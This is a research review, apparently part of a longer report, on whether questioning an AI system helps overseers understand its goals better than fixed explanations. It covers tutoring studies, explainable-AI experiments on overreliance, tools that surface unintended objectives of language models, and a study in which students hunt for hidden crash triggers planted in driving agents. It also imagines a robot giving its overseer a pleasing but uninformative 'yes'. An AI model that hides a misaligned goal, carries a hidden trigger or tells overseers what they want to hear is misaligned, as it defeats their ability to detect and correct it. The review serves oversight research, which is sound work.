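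In *Comparing Learning from Observing and from Human Tutoring* (2014), Muldner, Lam and Chi repeated the comparison with 50 students and a different subject, diffusion. They also recorded the same tutors lecturing on the same material without a student. As before, pairs who watched a dialogue did about as well as the tutored students. On the harder questions, which required students to apply the ideas to new situations, pairs who watched a lecture made no significant progress, although they had the same workbook and instructions to discuss it.

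Chi, Kang and Yaghmourian (2017), in *Why Students Learn More From Dialogue- Than Monologue-Videos*, looked for the cause and found that the two groups of watchers behaved differently. Those who saw dialogues made about 45 substantive comments each, compared with 28 for those who saw lectures, and attempted more of the workbook. The lectures covered at least as many of the relevant concepts as the dialogues, and nothing the tutors or students did in the recordings reliably predicted how much the watchers learned. But there were only ten pairs in each group, so the researchers could easily have missed a modest effect of something in the recordings.

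For the same reason, the watchers' near-tie with tutored students doesn't prove that watching works as well as being tutored. Still, the result matters when comparing interactive questioning with a static explanation, because a recording of a conversation is itself a static explanation. If overseers learned as much from a recording of an expert questioning the coffee robot as from questioning it themselves, the expert would need to question it only once.

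### How often and how well do learners ask?

In most tutoring, the tutor asks the questions. An overseer is in the learner's position but has to ask them, so evidence on how learners ask questions is more relevant. Graesser and Person recorded tutoring sessions with 27 college students learning research methods and 13 seventh-graders having trouble with algebra. Each student asked about 26.5 questions an hour. By their estimate, a student in a classroom asks about 0.11 an hour, or roughly one every nine hours. Removing the audience and the competition for the teacher's attention therefore greatly increases how much people ask, although the tutors still asked 80% of the questions.

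The students' questions were less impressive in quality. On a standard scale of educational depth, 92% asked only for knowledge, such as facts, terms or principles, and did not require anyone to apply or evaluate it. Graesser and Person also counted questions about why an expected event did not happen, such as "Why isn't there an interaction?" These come closest to contrastive questions, and they made up only 3% of students' questions in each group.

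Students asked most of their questions to establish what they and the tutor both knew, and in 89% of those they wanted to confirm a belief, as in "Doesn't a factorial design have two independent variables?" An overseer with the same habit might ask, "You keep away from electronics, don't you?" Students asked only 29% of all their questions to fill a gap in their knowledge, and contradictions or puzzling facts prompted about four-fifths of those. This fits Miller's point that people ask for explanations when something surprises them.

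In the first half of the college course, students who asked more questions tended to have lower exam scores (a correlation of −0.56). In the second half, students whose questions more often called for reasoning tended to have higher scores (0.47). Practice with a tutor may have taught good students to ask better questions, but the topics had also changed, so the researchers could not be sure of the cause.

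Software can increase the number of questions much further. Graesser and Person describe a program in which students pointed to part of a picture or text and picked a question from a menu. They asked about 135 questions an hour, partly because they could learn only by asking. A menu also saves people from thinking up good questions themselves, but someone has to write it, and an overseer could pick "Why not the path that stays further from the laptop?" only if the menu's author had thought of laptops.

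### Language-model tutors

Language models can now hold the open-ended conversations that Why2-Atlas could not, and some trials have found large benefits. Kestin, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, randomly assigned 194 Harvard physics students to study one topic with an AI tutor at home and another in a class where they worked through problems together. The researchers gave the tutor worked solutions and instructed it to guide students one step at a time. Students typically learned more than twice as much with the tutor, in less time. Because the trial compared the tutor with a class, it cannot show whether students would have learned as much from a well-written text.

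Help can also hinder learning. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. During mathematics practice, some used an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, some used a version that gave teacher-designed hints instead of answers, and some had only their books and notes. Chatbot users scored 48% higher in practice than the students without AI, and users of the hint-giving version scored 127% higher. On a later exam taken without help, the chatbot users scored 17% lower than the students who had never had AI. The hint-giving version largely avoided this harm.

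Both versions were interactive, but what students learned also depended on who did the thinking. Likewise, an overseer who asks a system to summarise its own aims and judge whether they are acceptable may feel well informed without getting any better at spotting a bad aim.

### Who knows the right answer?

VanLehn's chapter in *Interactive Task Learning* relates human tutoring to people teaching bots and bots teaching people. The tutors in that comparison are experts in their subject. The coffee robot takes the tutor's place when it explains itself to its overseer, but it does not know what it should want. The overseer knows this, or can at least recognise it. Because the robot gives laptops no weight, it has no reason to notice that its overseer has misunderstood, let alone to mention them.

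This removes the benefit of feedback. A tutor can object when a student concludes that the truck exerts more force than the car, but an overseer who concludes that the robot avoids electronics may hear nothing in the conversation that contradicts this. The overseer could instead get feedback by predicting which path the robot will take on a new table and then watching it.

Explaining information in one's own words helps only if the information is sound. Students in the tutoring experiments had a correct text or a competent tutor to work from. An overseer who works hard to make sense of a misleading answer may come to believe it more firmly.

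The equal results for dialogue and text also depended on knowledge that an overseer may lack. VanLehn and colleagues could write a text that corrected the likely misconceptions because they had studied written solutions by 120 students and transcripts of a physicist tutoring others, so conversations had helped shape the text. Developers could do something similar for common errors in learned rewards, such as confusing features that happened to occur together in training. They could not do this for unforeseen errors, and the experiments do not show whether a conversation would uncover those.

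The effect of difficulty seems more likely to carry over. An overseer reading a technical account of a complicated reward function is much like a beginner reading an advanced physics text. Asking what a term means could help a great deal, as long as the answers are honest. The need to match content carries over fully, because a fair comparison requires it regardless of who knows what. So does the evidence about questioners, since overseers have the same limits of attention and imagination as students, though training might improve their questions.

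The roles can also be reversed, with the overseer as a tutor looking for a misconception and the robot as the student who has it. *Inferring what the student knows in one-to-one tutoring* (Person, Graesser and colleagues, 1994) found that the quality of students' answers was the most reliable guide to what they understood, while their replies to "Do you understand?" were very misleading. Graesser and Person suggest that students say yes to be polite, to avoid looking ignorant, or because they can't tell that they are confused. A robot trained to please its owner could give an equally uninformative yes to "Are you careful around electronics?" Asking the robot to choose between a short path past the laptop and a longer one around it would be a better test.

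## Do people understand a model better after a conversation than after a fixed explanation?

The tutoring experiments measured how well people learned subjects such as physics. Several research groups have since run similar comparisons in which people learn about an AI model. Some participants ask questions about it, others read a report or look through charts, and then everyone takes a test. The models make predictions, such as whether a photograph shows a cat or whether an applicant deserves a loan. Like the coffee robot, they give weight to features and can get the weights wrong, although they don't pursue goals.

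The results conflict. In some experiments people understood more after asking questions, in others they did not, and in one, people who talked with a language model did worse than people who had charts. The experiments also differ in who gave the answers, whether both groups had the same information, and what the researchers counted as understanding.

### Better scores after asking questions

Zhang, Yang and Li (2023), in *May I Ask a Follow-up Question?*, asked 120 university students and staff to pick the most accurate of three image-recognition networks, a task much like an overseer's. The networks' accuracies ranged from 56.5% to 84.1% on a standard collection of images, but all three had given the same labels to the five photographs participants saw. Participants could judge the networks only by explanations marking the parts of each photograph that a network had relied on. For example,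 a network that recognises a Siamese cat by its head and body is a better choice than one that relies on the background.

Half the participants then typed questions to what they believed was an AI system, but a human expert wrote the replies. The other half spent 15 minutes, the average length of a conversation, reading the fixed explanation. Everyone then took the same test again. Each participant saw either a LIME explanation, which outlines the important regions of a photograph, or a Grad-CAM explanation, which colours them as a heatmap.

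| Explanation | Group | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Conversation | 38% | 53% |
| LIME | Reading | 37% | 40% |
| Grad-CAM | Conversation | 82% | 92% |
| Grad-CAM | Reading | 81% | 79% |

People with LIME explanations started barely above chance, which was 33%. Conversation helped them answer about 0.75 more questions correctly out of five. The gain was 0.5 questions for people with Grad-CAM explanations, whose first answers were mostly correct already.

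The conversation itself may not explain all of the improvement, because the two groups did not get the same information. The experts could explain whatever they were asked about, while the readers had only the fixed explanation. Of the 397 questions that participants asked, 68% concerned basic concepts or how the explanation methods worked, and a longer text could have answered most of these.

But whoever wrote that text would have needed to know what to include. Several participants took the word "heatmap" literally and thought the network recognised animals by their body heat. Others confused the explanation method with the network it was explaining. Zhang and colleagues report that they often could not anticipate such questions, although they were experts. One sentence would clear up the confusion about heat, but the need for it emerged only in conversation.

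*Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems* (Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues, 2024; XAI means explainable AI) came much closer to keeping the content the same across groups. The study used a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year from facts such as age and occupation. One group chose from a menu of seven kinds of question and read the system's answers in a chat window. The other group got all the same answers at once in a written report. Two of the questions were close to contrastive ones: what would have to be different for the model to change its prediction, and what would happen if a single feature changed.

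Participants first predicted the model's output for several people without any help. In the learning phase, they made a prediction, saw the model's prediction, studied the explanations and then predicted the output for a slightly altered version of the same person. Finally, they repeated the first test without explanations. The two groups did about equally well on the first test and during the learning phase, but the group that could ask questions did better on the final test (p = 0.004).

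The published test statistic implies that a randomly chosen questioner would outscore a randomly chosen reader about 65% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The p-value appears to come from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.008, which is still fairly strong evidence.

The exclusions are a bigger concern. The researchers recruited 200 people but analysed only 107, of whom 53 had asked questions and 54 had read the report. They dropped people who failed attention checks, hurried or did not finish. They also dropped anyone who justified a final answer by citing "work-life balance", a feature they had added that had no effect on the prediction. Someone who cited it may have been careless, or may have tried hard and misunderstood the model. If one kind of explanation produced more of these misunderstandings, excluding those people would distort the comparison.

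Mindlin and colleagues also compared the 15 questioners who improved most with 15 who improved least. The best learners typically asked first which features mattered most, then what would happen if one of them changed. They also asked more questions and combined them in more varied ways. The weakest learners more often started with a single feature and stopped sooner. This suggests a sensible order for an overseer's questions, but people who were already more careful may simply have asked more questions.

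Both groups rated answers about changing a single feature least useful, although the best learners had relied on them most. Participants' ratings were therefore a poor guide to which answers helped.

### Following wrong advice

A person who questions a model may come to trust it more than it deserves. Overreliance means following a system's output when one's own judgement would have been right. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) reports an experiment that measured overreliance in 306 people, who each judged ten loan applications. For each application, they first decided alone whether the applicant was creditworthy. They then saw a model's recommendation, which came with explanations in most groups, and could change their minds. The researchers chose the applications so that the model was right about seven and wrong about three.

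One group got no explanations. A second had a dashboard with five kinds of explanation, which they could open one at a time. A third got the same five kinds through a chat window with menus, and a fourth used a version of this chat that also directed them to the features they had given as reasons for their first decision. The fifth group could type any question to an assistant based on the language model GPT-4, which chose among the five kinds of explanation and put the results into words.

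| | No explanation | Dashboard | Menu chat | Menu chat using own reasons | GPT-4 chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average minutes spent | 22 | 34 | 52 | 45 | 62 |
| Final decisions that were correct | 62% | 65% | 67% | 64% | 63% |
| Final decisions that agreed with the model | 74% | 86% | 89% | 85% | 89% |
| Switched to right advice after a wrong first answer | 35% | 50% | 60% | 52% | 48% |
| Kept a right first answer despite wrong advice | 57% | 29% | 23% | 26% | 11% |

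The last row shows correct self-reliance, which is how often people whose first answer was right kept it after receiving wrong advice. They did so 57% of the time without explanations, 29% with the dashboard, and 11% with GPT-4. Each participant received only three wrong recommendations, so individual scores are rough, but the differences between the three groups are statistically significant.

Explanations also seemed to help people accept good advice, but only the ordinary menu chat did significantly better than no explanation. The benefits and the harm roughly cancelled out. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, and none matched the 70% the model achieved alone.

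He and colleagues found no significant difference in understanding or trust between either menu chat and the dashboard, and they conclude that they found no support for their hypothesis about understanding. The GPT-4 group did significantly worse than the dashboard group and both menu chat groups on the one objective measure of understanding. These results do not support the claim in their abstract that the conversational interface can produce better understanding and higher trust than the dashboard.

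That measure is flawed, however, because it compared the three features that participants said had most influenced their own decisions with the features that had most influenced the model. Someone who fully understood the model's reasons but rejected them would have scored badly. This can't easily explain the GPT-4 group's low score, since its members agreed with the model as often as anyone. But the flaw matters for oversight, because an overseer sometimes has to understand a model's reasons and reject them.

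The experiment is also limited evidence about fixed explanations because the dashboard was itself interactive. People chose what to open and could change an applicant's details to see a new prediction. He and colleagues also added the GPT-4 group later, outside their registered plan, so they did not randomly assign people between it and the other groups. Differences between the participants may account for part of that group's result.

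Even so, this kind of overreliance would be a serious problem for an overseer. Suppose the coffee robot's owner feels that the robot should have gone around the laptop. If a fluent conversation about the advantages of short paths changes the owner's mind, the owner has given up the judgement that could have exposed the error.

### Felt and measured understanding

He and colleagues suspect that an illusion of explanatory depth caused the overreliance. People often think they know how a zip or a bicycle works until someone asks them to explain it step by step. *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues, 2026) describes the illusion as a bias in which being given explanations leads people to overestimate how well they understand a model. A conversation could strengthen it, because someone who gets a smooth answer to every question may feel that there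 is nothing left to ask.

This interpretation is plausible, but He and colleagues did not measure the illusion, which would have required comparing how well people thought they understood the model with how well they could explain or predict it. Their exploratory analysis does show that perceived and actual understanding can differ. People who felt that the explanations had improved their understanding were no more accurate than others (a correlation of 0.05), but they agreed with the model more often (0.25) and were less likely to keep a correct answer against its advice (−0.29). Scores on the objective measure of understanding were correlated with accuracy (0.33), although people with high scores were also less likely to keep a correct answer.

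People can underestimate their understanding too. Before any conversation, the participants in Zhang and colleagues' study who saw Grad-CAM explanations chose the best network 81% or 82% of the time, but rated their understanding only slightly above 4 on a scale of 1 to 7. Both the ratings and the scores rose after the conversations. In Mindlin and colleagues' experiment, the questioners predicted the model better than the readers did but did not feel that they understood it better, so a questionnaire about their understanding would not have shown the benefit of asking questions.

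Many studies rely on people's impressions. *Tell me more* (Wijekoon, Corsar and colleagues, 2024) compared two chatbots that explained loan decisions to 54 people. Only one let people follow up on an explanation, and its users were generally more satisfied, but the study did not test whether they understood the decisions better. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) reports that adding text written by a language model to explanatory charts raised perceived understanding by 0.35 points and perceived trust by 0.26 on a five-point scale. Much of the extra trust seemed to come from people feeling that they understood the charts, so text that created that feeling without improving understanding might also have raised trust.

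Measuring how well people and a model perform together also does not show how well people understand the model. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) reviews experiments in which misleading explanations made such teams less accurate. The explanations may have given people a false picture of the model or changed only how often they followed its advice. To find out which, researchers would need to test separately what people know about the model.

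Mathur and Desai (2026), in *Explanations as Dialogues*, give an example of how conversation could add to the confusion. A man planning a trip asks an AI assistant why it recommended a destination, and it replies that he had mentioned travelling with a child and liking the outdoors. He is satisfied, but he can't tell whether these facts influenced the recommendation or whether the assistant only used them afterwards to justify it. The paper offers no data, but the example shows how a reply can seem convincing because it repeats what the listener said earlier.

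### Looking for a model's mistakes

An overseer needs to find out what is wrong with a model as well as what it does. Kruschel and colleagues tested whether people could do this in a small preliminary study. They trained a model to predict hourly bicycle rentals from the weather, season and time of day, but deliberately gave it too little data, so it learned some implausible patterns, such as higher demand in strong winds. Most people know enough about cycling to find that odd, much as the coffee robot's owner knows enough about laptops.

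The researchers recruited 42 people whose jobs involved making decisions. All of them saw the model's predictions and charts of how each feature affected those predictions. Part of the study's design compared two kinds of extra help. One group could question an assistant based on a language model, and the other had a fixed list of questions and answers. The researchers wrote the list from questions people had asked in earlier trials and topics the assistant was meant to cover, so the two groups had similar but not identical information.

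Participants practised on 16 cases, half of which the model predicted badly, and learned the true number of rentals each time. They then made new predictions without feedback or help. Finally, they answered eight questions about how the model worked and eight about where it went wrong. For each question about where it went wrong, they chose from six options the range of a feature's values in which the model made large errors.

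| | Conversation | Fixed questions and answers | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding the model | 50% | 47% | 20% by guessing |
| Identifying its errors | 34% | 31% | 17% by guessing |
| Average error in predicting rentals | 100.7 | 97.9 | 120.6 for the model alone |

Both groups found errors more often than they would have by guessing, and both predicted rentals better than the model did. No difference between the groups was statistically significant. Kruschel and colleagues expect that a much larger sample would not change this, because the differences are so small. But their figures are also compatible with a meaningful effect. The effect on identifying errors could be anything from a loss of roughly 7 percentage points to a gain of roughly 13.

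Participants also made only modest use of the help, even though they spent an average of 74 minutes on the study. The charts may have been clear enough without it, and the feedback in the practice cases may have taught people where the model failed. The researchers had also told everyone that the model was imperfect. An overseer who has seen only good behaviour does not have that warning or feedback.

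### Reading too much into an explanation

Someone can read an explanation correctly and still draw a conclusion it doesn't support. Suppose a chart for the coffee robot shows how much each feature contributed to the score of one path, and the contribution of "nearness to the laptop" is zero. If there was no laptop in the room, the contribution would be zero whatever weight the robot gave that feature, so the chart can't show whether the robot has learned to avoid laptops. But an overseer might easily conclude that the robot had kept a safe distance from one.

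For *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people without training in machine learning about a model that scored applications for a higher credit limit. The participants usually understood what an explanation showed directly. When the researchers asked about something it did not show, the participants rarely noticed and relied on their own assumptions. One explanation listed the smallest changes that would have earned an applicant a better score, and seven participants assumed that the features being changed had mattered most to the original score. All nine judged a feature's importance from a curve that showed only how the score would change if that feature varied.

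Giving people more information did not reliably correct these mistakes. Participants given a dashboard with all three explanations often kept relying on their favourite and treated any apparent agreement with the others as confirmation. A chatbot that answered each question with the appropriate explanation did little better, because it never told people that their earlier inference was wrong. Being able to ask questions therefore may not clear up a misunderstanding, since people who do not realise they have misunderstood have no reason to ask.

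Xuan and colleagues therefore built a chatbot that checks whether the explanation on the screen can answer the user's question. If it can't, the chatbot says why and shows one that can. In an online study with 316 people, one group saw only an explanation with a short note, a second used a version of the chatbot that explained the limits of the explanation but didn't offer another, and a third used the full chatbot. Both chatbot groups had to ask at least five questions about each of two applicants. Everyone then took a test on new applicants without the chatbot, and the right answer to some questions was "cannot tell from this explanation".

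| Correctly recognised that the explanation could not answer | Explanation only | Limits explained | Full chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributions of each feature | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| Curves for changing one feature | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

People who had used the full chatbot did better on questions that the explanation answered, as well as on those where "cannot tell" was correct. If they had only become more inclined to answer "cannot tell", that should have lowered their scores on the first kind of question. Their impressions of the explanations improved far less than their scores, and they did not find the explanations significantly easier to understand than the other groups did.

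The study does not show that this improvement required a conversation. The group without a chatbot had less information and spent about 10 minutes on the study, compared with about 16 for the other groups. A page listing the common misreadings, with a correction and a better explanation for each, might have worked as well. Xuan and colleagues had already written down the misreadings from their interviews for the chatbot's knowledge base. Unlike such a page, the chatbot can pick out the correction a particular user needs.

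### Why do the results differ?

The five experiments varied several things at once:

| | Who answered | How people asked | Did the other group have the same information? | What the test measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Human expert | Free text | No | Choosing the best of three models | Conversation better |
| Mindlin and colleagues | Program | Menu | Yes | Predicting the model's output | Questions better |
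| He and colleagues | Program or GPT-4 | Menu or free text | Largely, in an interactive dashboard | Sharing the model's reasons; resisting wrong advice | Menu chats no better than dashboard; GPT-4 worse |
| Kruschel and colleagues | Language model | Free text | Largely | Understanding the model; finding its errors | No clear difference |
| Xuan and colleagues | Language model with prepared notes | Free text | No | Recognising an explanation's limits | Conversation better |

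Mindlin and colleagues compared a menu chat with a report that showed everything at once, whereas He and colleagues compared one with a dashboard that let people choose one explanation at a time. If the benefit comes from choosing what to look at next, the dashboard already provided it, and adding a chat window would change little. That explanation would reconcile the two results, but nobody has tested it by comparing a report, a dashboard and a menu chat in the same experiment. If it is right, an overseer could get much of the benefit from a well-organised set of pages.

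Who answers the questions probably matters too. Zhang and colleagues' experts knew the subject and could recognise a confused question. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and current language models are far more capable, so they might explain a model better. *SimXAI* (2026) reports that improving the conversational part of an earlier system, TalkToModel, helped people answer more questions correctly in less time. But a more capable assistant may also be more persuasive, and in He and colleagues' experiment, overreliance was highest where the answers were most fluent. One way to avoid this, suggested by Xuan and colleagues' chatbot, is for the assistant to point out what an explanation can't show.

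A conversation can't help people who don't ask questions. Zhang and colleagues' conversations averaged 27 turns, and Xuan and colleagues required everyone with a chatbot to ask ten questions. Kruschel and colleagues let participants choose how much to ask, and they asked little and showed no measurable gain. Readers can be just as passive; *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports that participants often did not read the explanations in detail. But effort alone does not explain the differences in results, since He and colleagues' GPT-4 group spent the most time and relied most on wrong advice.

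Newer and larger studies have mostly not compared conversations with fixed explanations. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026) divided 131 people between two interfaces for exploring a planning program's explanations, one of which used a language model. *SimXAI* compared two chat systems. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a meta-analysis that updates itself as new studies appear, found that AI improved people's performance more when it gave an explanation (p = 0.002). It did not separate conversations from fixed explanations, and studies with and without explanations may differ in other ways.

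The choice of test may matter most to an overseer. In Mindlin and colleagues' experiment, people earned points for predicting the model's output, whether or not that output was sensible. Someone who knew that the coffee robot always takes the shortest level path would get full marks on such a test, even if they had never considered that the path should avoid laptops. To find the fault, they would also have to compare what the robot does with what they want. Only Kruschel and colleagues' test of error identification came close to measuring this.

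## Can people find an agent's wrong goal, and does asking help?

An agent's goal is harder to check than a prediction of bicycle rentals, which anyone can later compare with the true figure. The goal shows only over a long run of actions, few of which are plainly right or wrong. People who get a fixed explanation often can't tell what an agent's goal is, even when they choose from a list of four. One small experiment suggests that they do better when they can ask to see particular situations, although the fault in that experiment was not a wrongly learned preference.

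### Naming the goal from a fixed explanation

Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, trained four agents to play Ms. Pacman, a game in which the player eats dots in a maze and avoids ghosts. (XRL stands for explainable reinforcement learning, and reinforcement learning is training by reward.) One agent earned a point for each dot. Another earned a point for each ghost it ate and for each energy pill, which makes ghosts edible for a while. A third earned half a point for every moment it stayed alive, and the fourth lost half a point for every such moment, so it did best by dying quickly.

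A hundred people each saw 16 explanations, four of each kind, and picked the agent's goal from the four possibilities. Guessing would have been right 25% of the time.

| What people saw | Correct goal | Rated understanding (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Chart and description of the rewards the agent expected over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
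| Description of the agent's next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Picture highlighting what most influenced the next action | 22.5% | 3.23 |

People did better than guessing on all four goals only with the video, and only 11 people got all four of their video questions right. The reward chart helped mainly with the agent that did best by dying, which people identified 50.5% of the time. It was the only agent with negative rewards, so people could identify it from the minus sign alone.

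That agent's case is the most like an overseer's problem, because nobody would want its goal. People who watched the video identified the goal in 45 of 100 answers, but in 49 they said the agent was hunting ghosts or trying to survive. Those who saw the highlighted pictures most often said it was eating dots. People who read about the next action chose "survive" or "eat dots" in 255 of 400 answers, although all four goals came up equally often. Towers and colleagues suspect that people prefer to believe an agent is doing something sensible. They did not test this, but if they are right, overseers will tend to mistake a bad goal for a sensible one.

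People's confidence did not reliably indicate whether their answers were right. With the video, accuracy rose from 31% when people were unconfident to 60% when they were very confident. With the descriptions of the next action, very confident answers were right only 21% of the time. People also felt they understood those descriptions almost as well as the video, despite a gap of 24 percentage points in accuracy.

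Three of the four methods, including the video, came from the first author's earlier work. Some participants said that the task or the explanations confused them, and each explanation covered a single moment of play, whereas an overseer could study many. But participants always had a list that included the right goal, which an overseer would not have. Towers and colleagues add that two earlier experiments with agents trained on different rewards, one by Septon and colleagues and one by Huber and colleagues, also found that people performed poorly but were highly confident.

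Other fixed explanations have had mixed results. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* reports an experiment in which 124 people tried to understand an agent in a simple strategy game. Each person saw highlighted pictures, bar charts of expected rewards by type, both, or neither. Only those who saw both understood the agent significantly better than those who saw neither.

*ACTER* (2024) showed non-experts a simulated car crashing and explanations of how different earlier actions would have changed the outcome. These participants were no better at identifying and correcting the failure than people whose explanations didn't suggest anything the car could have done. *ACTER* concludes that such explanations don't help non-experts diagnose failures. The comparison doesn't support a conclusion that broad, because both groups saw explanations.

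### Choosing examples that show an objective

A language model's training can also reward objectives its developers did not intend. *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin, 2026) introduces Obj-Disco, a program that looks for such objectives. It uses another language model to describe how replies change across copies of a model saved at successive stages of training. It keeps the descriptions that best account for the reward and gives each one a weight. In one run, "Increase response length and verbosity" got a weight of 0.27.

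To illustrate an objective, the program picks a few prompts and shows the model's replies to each at every stage. It favours prompts that cover different topics and whose replies closely follow the overall trend. To score variety, it counts the examples from each topic and adds up the square roots of those counts. Four examples from one topic score 2, while one example from each of four topics scores 4.

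Chen and colleagues showed people sets of examples and asked which of four objectives each set illustrated. People chose correctly 39.9% of the time when a program had selected the examples. With random examples, they chose correctly 25.5% of the time, which was no better than guessing.

The program did better when it stated the objectives itself. Chen and colleagues ran it on a model trained with a reward that was supposed to encourage helpfulness. One of the objectives the program listed was to "increase permissiveness in discussing illegal or unethical acts", with a weight of 0.08. In 34 runs, it listed a misaligned objective 58.8% of the time, as judged by a language model. A version restricted to 15 objectives written in advance did so 44.1% of the time, and a language model that guessed from a random sample never did. An overseer only has to recognise a stated objective like the one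 about illegal acts as bad, which is much easier than working it out from examples. This favours a fixed list of suspected objectives, provided the program has put the right one on it.

### How much of a reward can people take in?

If the reward function is a weighted sum of features, developers can show people the weights. In *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022), Lindsay Sanneman and Julie Shah compared this approach with many others and found that showing the reward directly worked well for both simple and complex rewards. But as the number of features grew, people understood the reward less and reported a heavier workload. Giving them complete or nearly complete information also added to the workload. For complex rewards, summaries that grouped features helped people understand the reward better than any other approach except showing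 it directly, and they reduced the workload.

*Transparent Value Alignment* (Sanneman, 2023), a thesis on explaining what robots have learned to value, analysed four possible measures of how well a person understands an agent's reward and found two components. One is how closely the person's idea of the reward's features and weights matches the agent's, and the other is how closely the behaviour they expect matches the agent's behaviour. *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI* (Sanneman, Tucker and Shah, 2023) used a test of each.

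People ranked the features by importance. The score is the number of pairwise rankings that appear in both the person's list and the true list, divided by the number that appear in either. The coffee robot's true order is tilt, length, laptop. If its overseer thinks the order is tilt, laptop, length, the two lists agree that tilt matters more than length and the laptop, but disagree about which of those two matters more. The lists share two of four distinct rankings, so the score is 0.5.

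For behaviour, people drew the path they thought was best under the agent's reward function, and the researchers scored it as follows:

Score = 1 − [R(best path) − R(person's path)] / [R(best path) − R(worst path)]

Suppose the coffee robot's only options are the direct path A, the detour B and the path C that tilts the cup. Under the robot's own weights, these paths score −5, −8 and −12. An overseer who wrongly thinks the robot avoids laptops would draw the detour and get 1 − 3/7, or about 0.57. But in a room without a laptop, the overseer would draw the robot's own path and get a perfect score. In that room, only the ranking test would reveal the false belief.

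Sanneman, Tucker and Shah applied both tests to a grid of 25 squares, each worth between −1 and +1. People saw a simplified map that merged the squares into no more than eight regions. The less accurately a map showed the values, the worse people did on the ranking (correlations of −0.83 and −0.97 for two kinds of grid) and on the path (−0.68 and −0.63). More detailed maps increased the workload on one kind of grid (0.53), but the effect on the other was smaller and not statistically significant (0.23). In a task with more complicated pictures, where the rewards depended on colours, people's rankings still reflected the map's accuracy, but their paths did not.

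A simplified explanation of the coffee robot might merge tilt and nearness to the laptop into "carefulness", which would hide the missing weight. A full list would show the missing weight, but the overseer of a robot with hundreds of features might overlook it. Letting people ask for detail where they want it could help, but Sanneman and colleagues did not test that.

Well-chosen demonstrations can also teach people a reward. AIhub describes experiments in which such teaching cut the shortfall in people's test answers by 64% compared with a baseline, although it took more mental effort. Like the ranking and path-drawing tests, these experiments did not measure whether people notice that a reward is wrong.

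Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, came closer to testing whether people can reject a bad reward. They asked 11 people who work with reinforcement learning to select good reward functions for a test problem. To help, they offered a score of how closely each function's ranking of outcomes matched a human's. Without ties, the score is the number of pairs ranked the same way minus the number ranked in opposite ways, all divided by the total number of pairs. The coffee robot's owner ranks the three paths B, A, C, and the robot ranks them A, B, C. They agree on two pairs and disagree on one, so the score is (2 − 1)/3, or about 0.33.

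With this score, the practitioners' success rate was 41% higher than when they saw only the reward functions, and their reported workload was lower by a factor of 1.5. The group was tiny, but seeing a single number apparently helped experts choose, even though they couldn't ask questions.

### Asking to see the agent in action

*ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) came closest to testing whether asking questions helps people find what is wrong with an agent. The ASQ-IT tool lets users question an agent that drives a simulated car on a four-lane highway. The user describes a situation, and the tool finds video clips of the agent in that situation.

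The researchers first record the agent driving. An expert supplies yes-or-no descriptions called predicates, such as "in lane 1" or "behind another car", and a program works out which are true in each frame. The user then uses drop-down menus to specify how a clip should start and end, and what should change or stay the same in between. For the highway, the menus allow about 30,000 different queries.

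ASQ-IT translates each query into a formula of linear temporal logic, a formal language for describing the order in which things happen. Its operators include X ("in the next frame"), F ("eventually"), G ("always") and U ("until"). Suppose a user wants to see the car start in lane 1 behind another car, and stay behind a car until it reaches lane 4. The formula is

(lane-1 ∧ behind) ∧ X(behind U lane-4)

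where ∧ means "and". The program turns the formula into an automaton, a simple procedure that reads one frame at a time and keeps track of which parts of the formula have come true. It reads the recording forwards until a matching clip ends, then backwards to find where that clip began. Since it reads each frame at most twice, a search takes a fraction of a second. The user sees up to four matching clips, which the tool picks at random, and can load more or change the query.

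The menus limited what people could ask, but free-form requests had proved too vague for the program in early trials. One example was "The Frog can jump longer", written about an agent playing a different game. To check that people without special training could use the menus, Amitai and colleagues gave 40 of them six multiple-choice questions that involved matching queries to clips or written descriptions. On four of the questions, about 90% of people were right, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. About 90% of the mistakes came from confusing positions, such as "behind" and "in front of", or from misunderstanding what should change or stay the same during the clip.

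### Thirteen students and a hidden trigger

For their main experiment, Amitai and colleagues built each faulty agent by joining two separately trained policies, or ways of driving. One agent drove normally until it was in lane 2 and above another car on the screen, then switched to the second policy and tried to hit other cars. A different trigger made a second faulty agent head for the top lane.

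Thirteen graduate students who had taken a course in AI or machine learning tried to find the triggers. Eight used ASQ-IT, and the other five watched a fixed video summary of the agent made by HIGHLIGHTS, an algorithm that selects important moments. The summary had 40 varied clips, starting with the most important, and the students could go forwards or backwards through them but could not search.

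The students began with the agent that headed for the top lane and had to identify its trigger from four options. All eight students with ASQ-IT, who could test one option at a time, found the answer. Those with the summary had to wait for the options to appear, and mostly chose the one they had seen most often.

For the agent that tried to crash, the researchers told all the students what the fault was and showed them the same two clips of it. The students suggested possible triggers, then tested these with their tool and settled on one answer. An unrelated answer scored 0, a partly correct one 1 and the exact trigger 3. Only the first suggestions could score 2, which a student got for listing the exact trigger among several.

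| | ASQ-IT (8 students) | Video summary (5 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Average score for first suggestions | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Average score for final answer | 1.88 | 1.4 |
| Exact trigger among first suggestions | 2 students | 4 students |
| Exact trigger as final answer | 4 students | 1 student |
| Score went up | 4 students | 1 student |
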